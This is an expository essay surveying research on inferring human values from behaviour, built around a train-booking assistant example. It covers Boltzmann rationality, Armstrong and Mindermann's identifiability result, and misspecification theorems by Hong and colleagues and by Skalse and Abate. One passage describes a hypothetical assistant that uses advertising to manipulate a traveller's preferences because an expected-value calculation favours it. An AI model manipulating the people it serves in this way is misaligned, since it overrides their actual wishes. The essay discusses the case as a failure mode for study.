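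Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that networks trained on the same online data predicted laboratory choices poorly, and that networks trained on laboratory data predicted the online choices poorly. When one gamble was clearly better, online participants split their choices more evenly than laboratory participants did. Adding noise to a network trained on laboratory data, with some simulated participants guessing and the rest choosing less consistently, accounted for more than half of the discrepancy.

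So β depends partly on the setting. Suppose the same people choose the better gamble 88% of the time at home and 95% of the time in a laboratory. A learner that keeps β at 2 would infer a difference in value of 1 point from the choices at home and about 1.5 points from those in the laboratory, even though people's tastes had not changed.

The best evidence for noisy choice comes from games. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 90,000 decisions by 4,900 people in 2,416 two-player games, with no feedback between rounds. They scored models on a scale where random play is 0% and a neural network trained on the data is 100%. Nash equilibrium, which assumes that both players reason perfectly, scored 22%. A model that used the Boltzmann formula and assumed that players are risk-averse and think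 only one step ahead about their opponents scored 82%.

The three changes were made together, so the 60-point gain cannot be attributed to noise alone. The comparison is still the relevant one for an engineer choosing between assuming perfect players and assuming noisy ones. Much of the rest came from letting the noise vary. The score rose to 96% when a network could set the players' β and their beliefs about their opponents' β separately for each game. In games that were harder to work out, people chose less reliably and took longer, and in a follow-up experiment they reported being less sure of their choices.

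Roboticists have drawn a similar lesson. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function of the situation, so that a person can be reliable at one step of a task and erratic at another. The change is small and easy to compute, and it makes the model more realistic, but it also gives a value learner a second explanation for every choice it observes. If the traveller splits their bookings evenly between two trains, the trains may be equally good, or β may have been close to zero because the traveller was booking in a hurry.

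## Why observing more behaviour does not reveal the right human model

The assistant could not learn from more bookings of the same kind whether such a traveller was indifferent or in a hurry. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general and remains even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation.

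A human model, here called a planner, contains all of the person's skill and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible if together they produce the person's actual policy. Observing behaviour can show whether a pair is compatible, but it gives no information about the planner or the reward function alone.

Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the person's policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

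### Three explanations that fit perfectly

Suppose the traveller's whole policy covers three situations. They book the fast train for work trips and the direct train for holidays, but when they book a holiday after midnight, they choose the fast train because they are tired and it is at the top of the list. A friend would say the traveller wants speed for work and comfort on holiday, and makes mistakes at night. Three other explanations produce exactly the same bookings.

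| Explanation | How the traveller chooses | Points for the train they book | Points for the other train |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend's account | Higher score, or the top of the list after midnight | 1 (0 for holidays booked after midnight) | 0 (1 for holidays booked after midnight) |
| Perfect planner | Always the higher score | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational planner | Always the lower score | −1 | 0 |
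| Indifferent planner | Follows a fixed list of bookings, whatever the scores | 0 | 0 |

The perfect planner describes a traveller who wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. The anti-rational planner describes one who wants the opposite and fails every time, and the indifferent planner describes one who wants nothing.

An assistant would act very differently on each of these. With the first, it would keep booking the fast train for holidays planned at midnight. With the second, it would always choose the train the traveller would reject. With the third, any ticket would be as good as any other.

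Regret is the value lost by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one. If an assistant books one of two trains, each worth between −1 and 1 points, its regret is at most 2. An assistant that knows nothing about the reward function can limit its average regret to 1 by tossing a coin, and no other policy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem that an ignorant AI's regret is at least half of the maximum under some reward function, whatever the AI does.

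### Why simplicity does not exclude them

Many theories usually fit the same data, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. Learners can do the same with the prior 2^(−L), which favours theories with a short description length L. The paper's main result is that preferring simplicity does not identify the right human model.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Running a planner on a reward function takes very little code, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The three degenerate pairs are hardly longer than that description, so they are close to the minimum length. Once a program contains the policy, "one point for whatever the policy does" is a complete reward function, and a short loop can pick the action with the highest score. Reversing both halves of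 the friend's account gives a pair with the opposite values and almost the same length.

Suppose the shortest degenerate pair takes 10,020 bits and the friend's account takes 10,100. The degenerate pair then starts with odds of 2^80 to 1 in its favour. Both pairs predict every booking equally well, so no amount of data changes those odds.

Excluding the three pairs by hand would not help much, because a learner could use the indifferent planner in some situations and the perfect planner in the others. Penalising slow programs doesn't help either, because the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy, and a small change to the code makes the other two planners nearly as fast.

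Armstrong and Mindermann leave one step of their argument unproven. They conjecture that the friend's account is longer than the minimum, and support this with informal arguments. A reasonable account has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes the resulting offers but not which part of each offer is a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and an argument may change a person's mind about it.

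Critics have replied that a complicated account can still be the shortest. If the brain does compute behaviour from something like wants, the shortest program for the policy may already contain the true planner and reward function. The degenerate pairs are built from that program, so they would then be slightly longer. The critics add that, by the same reasoning, physicists could not separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions, since they could put all the complexity into either.

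The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, because a physicist who only wants to predict events can use any split that works, while a value learner needs the right one. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws the same distinction: we ascribe preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, not to predict what people will do. The critics are right that the conjecture is unproven, but even if it is false, the true pair would be shorter than the reversed pair by only the code for two minus signs. If that code takes ten bits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the true pair, and observing more behaviour does not change them.

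### What a learner has to assume

People regularly ascribe preferences to one another and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, assuming that people rarely work against their own goals excludes the anti-rational planner. Assuming that choices made when tired count for less would help the assistant to discount the midnight bookings.

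Asking the traveller doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because a policy covers what people say as well as what they book. If the traveller says, "I was tired, I meant to take the direct train", the assistant can still model them as a perfect planner who wanted to say exactly that, so it has to assume that people usually tell the truth about what they want.

Looking inside the person might help, as the paper's poker example shows. Alice has a very strong hand that Bob can beat only with two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have those two. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has them. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, we could check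 whether she estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner. Even then, we would have to know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" means what its label suggests, and a person's neurons have no labels.

In ordinary life, we would find out what Alice wants by watching her in other situations. This works because we already assume a lot about people, and even then it sometimes fails. In a well-known example, Bob, a long-term smoker, would go on smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts what he would do in many hypothetical situations, so it does well on the test Steinhardt suggested for inferred values. But Bob may smoke because he is addicted and in denial about the health risks, or because he is sure he would start again whatever he did, and an assistant that accepted the theory might offer him cigarettes.

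Some readers conclude the opposite, that Bob does prefer to smoke and is wrong about his own preferences. Observing Bob smoke again would not settle the disagreement, because both sides already expect him to smoke.

In 2015 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, isolated the difficulty in what he called "the easy goal inference problem". In this problem, a learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

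If the aim is only to match an expert, a more accurate model is always better, and the learner doesn't need to separate values from mistakes. To do better than the expert, the learner has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour not to copy, and making the model more accurate doesn't identify them. Christiano expects that describing how people depart from rationality would be about as hard as writing down a complete model of their behaviour. A simple model of mistakes can be good enough for a narrow task such as driving, but probably not for designing a city.

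In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a more general assumption called resource rationality, which treats many apparent mistakes as sensible ways of using limited time and attention. A person may follow a habit because planning afresh each time would take too much effort. A learner that assumes this gives more weight to decisions people make after longer thought, so it would rely more on the traveller's daytime bookings than on the midnight ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this may avoid the ambiguity that a preference for simple explanations leaves.

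Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and were more doubtful. They thought it would be extremely difficult in practice to redefine biases as optimal for the environment in which people evolved. Doing so would also assume that human goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which they do not.

### Learning the biases from data

A learner with some normative assumptions could try to infer the rest of the planner from examples. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people moving around small grids. Seven squares in each grid carried rewards or penalties, and each move had some chance of sending the person sideways instead of in the chosen direction.

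The researchers simulated an optimal person and five biased ones. One looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that moves would go as planned, and one was underconfident. The other two overvalued immediate rewards. The naive one walked into temptation, while the sophisticated one took a detour to avoid it. The researchers also simulated a noisy version of each person.

A neural network served as the planner, producing a policy from a map and a reward function. Once the researchers had trained it to behave like the simulated person, they could infer the reward function behind an observed policy by adjusting the network's reward function until its policy matched the observed one.

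The network was trained in two ways. In the first, the learner had the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples, learned the planner from those and inferred the rewards in the rest. In the second, it had none of the rewards but started with a network trained on perfect planners, then adjusted the planner and the rewards to fit the behaviour. The second method amounts to assuming that people are close to optimal.

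Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the available reward an agent would earn if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards. Averaged over the twelve simulated people, the first method scored 90% and the second 85–86%, depending on the training procedure. Learning the biases helped, since the same network scored 80% when it assumed Boltzmann rationality and 67% when it assumed perfect choice.

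However, the network was an imperfect planner. For the optimal person, an exact planning algorithm scored 98%, while the two learning methods scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, though their detailed results are more mixed. The exact algorithm beat both learning methods for all six people without noise, but it scored below 9% for two of the noisy ones and averaged 72% over all twelve.

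The appendix has the most direct evidence that a model can predict behaviour well without inferring values correctly. The researchers also trained a version that did not start from a perfect planner and could choose any planner and rewards that fitted the behaviour, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The table compares this version with the exact algorithm for the optimal person, using new grids with the same rewards but different walls to test the predictions.

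| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Available reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and rewards both learned, with no assumption of near-optimality | 72% | 3% |
| Exact planning algorithm | 26% | 98% |

The method that best predicted the person's moves recovered almost nothing of what the person wanted, while the worst predictor recovered nearly all of it. The worst predictor's accuracy was only 26% partly because several moves are often equally good, and the algorithm may pick a different one from the person. But anyone choosing between the two methods by their predictions would still have chosen the wrong one.

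These were simulated people with a few simple biases, and each kept the same bias in every grid. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, since real people have different habits for different tasks.

### Ascribing a utility function from behaviour alone

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* takes a more optimistic view. Kosoy accepts that for any policy there is a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. (A utility function does the same job as a reward function but can score a whole course of events at once.) She nevertheless argues that behaviour can be enough to identify what an agent wants. Her proposal amounts to giving each candidate utility function U a score:

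score(U) = K(simplest policy that does at least as well by U) − K(U)

Here K is the length of the shortest program, and "does well" means does well on average, according to the agent's beliefs about the world. The simplest version assumes those beliefs are known. The first term is large if only complicated behaviour could serve U as well as the agent's does, and the second penalises contrived candidates. We then ascribe to the agent the candidates with the highest or nearly highest scores.

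Suppose the traveller's policy takes 10,000 bits to describe. "Speed for work, comfort on holiday" takes 100 bits, and the shortest program that satisfies it as well as the traveller does takes 6,000, so it scores 6,000 − 100 = 5,900. "Exactly these bookings" takes about 10,000 bits, and so does the simplest policy that achieves it, so it scores about 0. If every outcome is worth nothing, all policies do equally well, including the shortest, so the score is again about 0. The reversed utility function scores below 0, because the traveller satisfies it so badly that a trivial program could do at least as well.

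The proposal therefore excludes all three degenerate explanations, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because it assumes that the person is good at getting what they want. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a very general one. The disagreement is about how much has to be added to behaviour, and Kosoy thinks very little is needed.

It remains an open question whether so little is enough. Kosoy conjectured that if an ideal agent's policy is optimal for two utility functions, the two must be essentially the same. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that changing the utility of something the agent never does can leave the same policy optimal. For example, if a traveller would never take the night bus, making it slightly worse would not change their bookings. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested ways to repair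 it.

Another reader noted that a short program can pursue a goal very effectively by brute force, yet would get a low score because it is short. Kosoy replied that the measure is a toy model and that a realistic one would also count computing time. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a related measure and gives algorithms for computing it. This measure is adapted from maximum causal entropy and measures how strongly behaviour is directed at a known utility function, or at any utility function in a chosen class.

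Kosoy also points out a problem like Christiano's. The inference can be exact only in the limit of a perfectly capable agent, and an AI could not improve on such an agent's choices. For a less capable agent, errors in the inferred utility function might cancel out whatever the AI gained by pursuing it better than the agent does. She suggests giving the AI an advantage that doesn't depend on finding the person's mistakes, such as a faster computer.

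### Whether there is a fixed reward function to find

Christiano warned that if we one day use cognitive science to find out what a person wants, the answer might be "Your question wasn't well defined." One reason is that preferences change. In an example from Shah and colleagues, people offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 typically choose to wait for the $110, but when the 30 days are up, they sometimes take the $100 at once. No constant discount factor can produce this reversal. With a daily factor of 0.95, for example, $110 on day 31 is worth $104.50 on day 30, so waiting is better whether the person chooses at the start or on day 30.

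Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose. In their model, a traveller choosing between trains first judges each one separately on cost, comfort and emissions. The traveller then tries to weigh these judgments against one another, which may not produce a ranking, and finally decides. The weighing depends on the context, so a ranking from one trip may not apply to the next. They conclude that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values, and that a general assistant should instead aim to meet the standards of a good assistant.

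If preferences can change, an assistant may also be able to manipulate them, as Armstrong and Mindermann discuss in an appendix. Suppose an assistant can leave a traveller alone, which is worth 10 points, or use advertising to turn them into someone who loves a cheap bus tour. The assistant assigns a 5% probability to the theory that the new preference reflects what the traveller really wants, in which case the tour is worth 100 points. Otherwise the tour is worth 6. The expected value of manipulation is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7, more than the 10 points for leaving the traveller alone, so the assistant manipulates them even though it is 95% sure that this makes things worse.

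Kosoy defends utility functions against the objection that people don't have them. She suspects that many findings about human irrationality would not replicate. She also argues that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational and, unless the stakes are too small, change it when they learn about it. That suggests to her that the errors come from noise or from limits on computation and information, and are not part of what people want. When a person's preferences change over time, their earlier and later selves might cooperate so well that they act as a single agent. If they don't, the theory may need extending, but Kosoy would start with the simplest model and give it up only if it clearly fails.

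Kosoy also argues that alignment presupposes values, because calling an AI "safe" or "good" makes sense only if we have more or less well-defined values for it to serve. She compares this to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though it has no exact definition, since nobody can say precisely which particles belong to the sun. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people want nothing in particular. It is less effective against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who agree that people have values and deny only that these always form one complete ranking.

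## How far a small error in the human model can move the inferred values

Even if people do have a reward function, and engineers supply the assumptions that behaviour alone cannot, their human model will still be slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied how such errors affect the inferred values. They proved one theorem supporting the possibility that slight errors can ruin the inferred values, which would make learning rewards from people look hopeless. They proved another supporting the possibility that the inferred values improve as the model does, which would make better psychology worth the effort.

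### Two policies and two distances

The reward function is set by a list of numbers θ, its parameters, which for the traveller might be the points lost per minute of travel and per change of train. The true policy π*(a | s; θ) gives the probability that a real person with parameters θ takes action a in situation s. The assumed policy π̃(a | s; θ) is the learner's human model. The person acts on the true parameters θ*, and the learner's maximum-likelihood estimate of them is θ̂. The error in the inferred reward is the squared distance ‖θ̂ − θ*‖².

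The error in the human model is the KL divergence between the two policies, which can be summarized across situations in two ways. The worst-case divergence is the largest value over all situations and parameters. The weighted divergence is the average over the situations the person actually meets. If the assistant's model is exactly right on ordinary days but off by 0.5 nats on strike days, which are one day in a hundred, the worst-case divergence is at least 0.5 nats and the weighted divergence is 0.005 nats.

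### A person built to mislead the learner

The negative theorem applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. It shows that a small error in the human model can still lead to badly wrong inferences, even when the error is small by the stricter, worst-case measure. For any dataset and any ε > 0, there is a possible person whose policy is within ε of the assumed one but whose values the learner gets badly wrong.

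Suppose the booking app has a slider from 0 (cheapest) to 1 (fastest), and the traveller sets it to 0.9. The assistant assumes that someone who puts speed first picks position a with probability density 2a, and that someone who puts price first picks it with density 2(1 − a). At 0.9 the densities are 1.8 and 0.2, so the assistant favours "speed first" by nine to one.

A price-first traveller might fit the model almost everywhere but be oddly drawn to one spot on the slider. In a stretch one millionth wide around 0.9, the density of their choices is 20 instead of 0.2. The divergence from the assumed policy is only about 0.00007 nats, and narrowing the stretch makes it as small as we like. Yet with a correct model of such people, the same observation would favour "price first" by eleven to one. The assistant infers the opposite because its model omits a quirk that no realistic amount of testing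 would find.

Hong and colleagues call such biases adversarial. The example shows why, since we designed the person to fit data we had already seen. This traveller lands in the strange stretch about once in 50,000 tries, so a new set of choices from the same person would almost certainly not mislead the assistant. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every nearby person and every dataset, but it doesn't show that any particular person would mislead a learner most of the time.

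The trick also needs actions that can be arbitrarily close together. On a slider with 100 notches, the same hundredfold increase would mean choosing one notch 20% of the time instead of 0.2%. That is a divergence of 0.74 nats, which is too large to count as a small error.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the negative theorem to argue for learning the human model from data instead of assuming one. A learned model may well be more accurate, but the theorem applies to small errors from any source.

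### When a small error stays small

The positive theorem adds a condition on the assumed policy. The policy must be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, which means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the graph is a hill that curves downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. The constant c > 0 measures that minimum curvature. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the weighted divergence:

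E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × weighted divergence

With unlimited data the reasoning is short. Score each θ by the average log probability that the assumed policy gives to the person's actions. The learner picks the top of this hill, θ̂. Because of the curvature, the score at θ* is lower than the score at the top by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. But no model predicts the person better than the person's true policy does, and the true policy's lead over the assumed one at θ* is exactly the weighted divergence. The drop from θ̂ to θ* therefore can't exceed that divergence, and rearranging gives the bound. (With limited data, chance adds an error of its own, even if the model is perfect.)

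For example, a direct train might be worth 1 point more to a traveller than a faster one. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 predicts that the traveller will book the direct train 73% of the time, but the traveller actually books it 80% of the time, a divergence of about 0.013 nats. Using the formula, the assistant infers from these bookings a difference of ln 4, or about 1.39 points, which is 0.39 too high. If the assistant only considers differences between −3 and 3 points, c is about 0.045, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.75 points.

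If the assistant considers leads between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the guarantee weakens to about 2 points, although neither the traveller nor the inferred value has changed. The hill gets flatter as choices become nearly certain. Under the formula, a traveller who books the direct train 99.9% of the time has a lead of 6.9 points, and one who books it 99.99% of the time has a lead of 9.2. The two travellers behave almost identically, so a tiny error in the model can shift the inferred value by more than two points.

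The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so researchers would have to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the largest error it allows.

### What log-concavity demands

For one-off choices where the Boltzmann formula's weights are easy to fit, the likelihood as a function of those weights has a single peak, though it may be flat in places. This may no longer hold when the person plans ahead. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of only three by three squares.

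A trip with one connection shows how the condition can fail. Suppose a traveller can stay at home, worth 0 points, or go to a hub and continue to either the coast, worth θ points, or the mountains, worth −θ. If the traveller will choose well at the hub, going there is worth the larger of the two, which is |θ|. With β = 1, the probability of going to the hub is 50% if θ is 0 and 95% if θ is 3 or −3. An assistant that sees only trips to the hub therefore faces two equally high peaks with a dip between them. It can tell that the traveller cares a lot about the destination, but not which one they want. A slight error in its model could make the wrong peak a little higher, and the inferred value would then be off by 6 points. The error comes from the data as much as from the model, since seeing one onward ticket would show which destination the traveller wants.

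Strong log-concavity also implies that no two settings of the parameters produce the same policy. If two did, every action would be more probable at the midpoint between them than at either setting, which is impossible because the probabilities add up to one. The condition therefore implicitly assumes that the reward function is identifiable. For comparisons between two answers, which depend only on the difference in score, the constant c is zero until someone fixes one of the scores.

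### False beliefs and short-sightedness

To use the theorem, one has to know how large the divergence is. Hong and colleagues bound it for two familiar biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about what actions lead to. For a Boltzmann chooser, if a bias changes each option's value by at most δ, it changes each action's log probability by at most 2βδ, so the divergence is at most 2βδ.

Suppose a person earns between 0 and 1 point at each step of a task. If the learner assumes a discount factor γ and the person uses γ′, the value of an option changes by at most the difference between 1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ′). If the person instead misjudges the probabilities of what happens next by at most η in total at each step, the value changes by at most γη/(1 − γ)².

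| Bias | Largest change in value, γ = 0.9 | Largest change in value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Person's discount factor is lower by 0.01 | 0.9 points | 50 points |
| Person misjudges probabilities by η = 0.01 | 0.9 points | 99 points |

The biases are the same size in both columns. But with γ = 0.99, all the rewards a person could ever collect are worth at most 100 points, so a bound of 99 excludes almost nothing. These are upper limits, and the real change may be much smaller. Still, the bounds are most reassuring for short tasks and become less so as people plan further ahead. In every case, the reward error is small only if log-concavity also holds.

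### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues ran experiments to test whether the effects of biases that nobody designed to be harmful match the first theorem or the second. They used three gridworlds, in which a simulated person moves between squares, and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft using its thrusters. They gave simulated people biases of the kinds covered by the bounds, and also tested demonstrators who were still learning the task. For a test closer to real behaviour, they trained a policy to imitate ten people and used it as a stand-in for the true human.

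Consistent with the positive theorem, more accurate human models went with more accurate inferred rewards. This is decent evidence that ordinary biases need not have the same effect as the spike on the slider.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about human values. Its reward functions had a single unknown parameter, so the learner could get that number wrong but could not mistake one motive for another, the error made with the traveller who avoids crowds. The policy cloned from ten players may also have missed the irregularities that make people hard to model. Finally, the game assigns the goal of landing a spacecraft, so an experimenter can check the inferred reward against it, but nobody has such a reference for what a person wants from life.

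### Whether the theorem measures the right thing

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) objects that distance between parameters is a poor measure of how different two reward functions are. Multiplying every score by 100 gives a reward function that is far from the old one but ranks all policies the same way. And if the direct train is worth 0.01 points more than the faster one, but the assistant infers that it is worth 0.01 less, the assistant would pick the wrong train every time even though the two reward functions are very close.

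In the second example, each wrong train leaves the traveller only 0.01 points worse off. In a one-off choice, an assistant whose scores are all within some distance of the true ones loses at most twice that distance. A small parameter error therefore limits regret in points, but it does not limit regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst options, which is how Skalse and Abate measure it. In the example, the assistant loses that whole gap. Their measure is more useful when the points have no natural unit, and under the Boltzmann formula they have none unless someone knows β.

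*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an observer watching someone who is still finding out what they like, and shows that the observer's success can depend on how it is measured. Suppose the observer knows only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can find good options by copying the person's latest choice. But for any method of estimating the options' scores, there is some such person for whom the average error does not shrink to zero. For example, a traveller who takes the direct train from the first day might prefer it by a tenth of a point or by ten points. The scores become learnable if the person follows the Boltzmann formula and their own estimates of the rewards converge to the truth, because the frequencies of their choices then show how far apart the scores are. The observer must still know the sum of the scores.

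The other objections concern the theorem's assumptions. Skalse and Abate point out that a unique best-fitting reward function rarely exists in practice, and describe strong log-concavity as "a rather opaque condition that is left mostly unexamined". Hong and colleagues leave open whether it holds in typical cases. In their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate add that ambiguity and model error have to be studied together, which seems right because strong log-concavity excludes ambiguity from the start. This exclusion also explains how they can prove that even the slightest error in the discount factor may lead to a very large error in the reward. Their proof allows different reward functions to fit the person's behaviour equally well, and the positive theorem doesn't. They say that restricting the set of reward functions might restore some of the reassurance, but only if the true one is still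 in the set.

More varied data can remove some of the ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that if a person follows the maximum-entropy model, watching them act on the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments can determine that function up to a constant. Watching them act under two different discount factors would also work, but an experimenter can change a person's environment more easily than their discount factor.

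*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for learning from someone whose behaviour fits a reward function near the true one, for example because they are a little mistaken about the goal. The learner's error then has two parts. More data shrinks the gap between its estimate and the reward function that fits the behaviour, but not the gap between that reward function and the true one. The learned reward ends up carrying over to new settings about as well as the person's own behaviour would.

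This result is more encouraging than the spike on the slider, but it assumes that a reward function close to the true one explains the mistakes. That assumption fails for the inattentive driver, because a reward function with a bonus for crossing ice is not close to one that rewards getting home safely.

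## Which errors in the human model leave the inferred values intact

The reassuring theorem of Hong and colleagues excludes cases in which several reward functions fit the person's behaviour equally well. Skalse and Abate allow for such cases and work out exactly which errors each standard human model can contain before the learner infers the wrong reward function. Their 2023 paper treats an inferred reward function as either right or wrong. In 2024 they measured how wrong it can be, and their synthesis from the same year examines how much the worst cases depend on the assumptions.

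Let f be the learner's human model and g the rule that the person really follows. Both turn a reward function into a policy. A person with the reward function R* behaves according to g(R*), and the learner looks for a reward function R_H that would produce the same behaviour under its own model:

f(R_H) = g(R*)

The learner has unlimited data, so the result doesn't depend on chance. The model f is robust to the error if, for any R*, every R_H that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate add that f must also lead to a reward function equivalent to R* when f is correct. Otherwise a model could count as robust only because the person happened never to behave in a way that the model could attribute to non-equivalent reward functions.

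Two reward functions can be called equivalent if the same policies are best under both. A stricter standard requires both to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when an AI cannot find the best policy and has to choose among worse ones.

### Changes to a reward function that change nothing

Some differences between reward functions never show up in behaviour and, as long as the environment stays the same, never matter. Potential shaping produces one kind. It gives each situation s a potential Φ(s), which can be any number, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

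R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a traveller can reach the coast directly or through a hub, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Giving the hub a potential of 10 adds 9 points to the leg into the hub and subtracts 10 points from every leg out of it. The second leg comes one step later, so its 10-point loss is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain.

Redistribution over successor states moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average:

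E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)]

S′ is the situation that happens to follow. If a connection works nine times in ten, we can add 1 point for catching it and subtract 9 for missing it, because the average change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. They also prove that a correct Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy model leaves only shaping and redistribution undetermined. A learner with either model, if it is correct, therefore always recovers the right ranking for the environment where it watched the person. If people choose perfectly, their behaviour shows which options are best but usually not how the others compare.

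### Errors that do no harm

An error in the human model leaves the inferred values intact exactly when it has the same effect as replacing the person's reward function with an equivalent one. The more a model infers from behaviour beyond what the task requires, the more error it can tolerate. For example, the Boltzmann model infers how much better one option is than another, but those amounts can be wrong if only the best policies matter.

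| Learner's human model | Recovers the best policies if | Recovers the full ranking if |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | The person gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest | The only error is in β |
| Maximum causal entropy | The person acts like a maximum-entropy chooser whose reward function has the same best policies | The only error is in the weight on randomness |
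| Perfect choice | There is no error | Not even then, except with one situation and two actions |

The condition for the Boltzmann model's best policies doesn't require choice probabilities to follow an exponential formula. A traveller who books the best of five trains 40% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time satisfies it, however bad some of the others are. But the condition has to hold in every situation, and people's mistakes are often systematic. A traveller who, after midnight, books whatever is at the top of the list breaks it, as does anyone who pauses so often that doing nothing is their most common action.

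People who follow the maximum-entropy model can break it too. Suppose the traveller who chooses between a direct train and a hub with three onward trains gets 1 point for the direct train but only 0.9 for each journey through the hub. With β = 1 and no discounting, the maximum-entropy traveller still goes to the hub 73% of the time, because it offers three good journeys instead of one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the hub is better by 1 point, when it is worse by 0.1.

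The full ranking is much harder to recover. The learner's error in β may depend on what the person wants, but the ranking is only safe if the person's β is the same in every situation. Suppose a traveller's best train beats the alternative by 1 point on work trips and by 2 points on holidays. The traveller books work trips carefully, with β = 2, and holidays carelessly, with β = 0.5. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers gaps of 2 points for work and 1 point for holidays. It picks the right train for each trip, but if only one trip can have the better train, it chooses the work trip, even though the better train matters more to the traveller on holiday. Lerner's version of the Boltzmann model, in which β varies with the situation, describes people like this traveller.

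A learner that assumes perfect choice takes whatever the person does to be best, so it tolerates no error in its model of how the person chooses. If two trains are equally good and the traveller always books the same one, the learner wrongly concludes that the other is worse. Skalse and Abate's definition counts this as a failure, which is a little harsh, because an assistant that acted on this conclusion would still book one of the best trains.

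### Measuring a near miss

A learner that slightly misjudges two nearly equal policies may still be useful. To measure how far off it is, Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. The calculation first removes the differences that don't matter. Among all the reward functions that shaping and redistribution can produce from R, it takes the one with the smallest length, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared rewards. It then divides that function by its length, which gives the standardised version s(R). The distance between two reward functions is half the ordinary distance between their standardised versions:

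d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The distance is 0 if the two rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

Suppose a traveller chooses every day among the same three trains, worth 2, 1 and 0 points. The first step subtracts the average, leaving 1, 0 and −1. If the learner infers 20, 10 and 0, its distance from the truth is 0. If it swaps the top two trains and infers 1, 2 and 0, the distance is 0.5, and if it infers 0, 1 and 2, the distance is 1. Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning that the two reward functions are almost unrelated. By their formula, however, 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the description fits a distance of 0.71 better.

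If the STARC distance is small, the regret from acting on the learned reward function is at most a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, the learned reward function ranks some policy above one that is much better. Any other measure with both properties differs from STARC by at most constant factors. In the swapped-trains example, the assistant books the second-best train every day and loses half of the gap between the best and worst policies.

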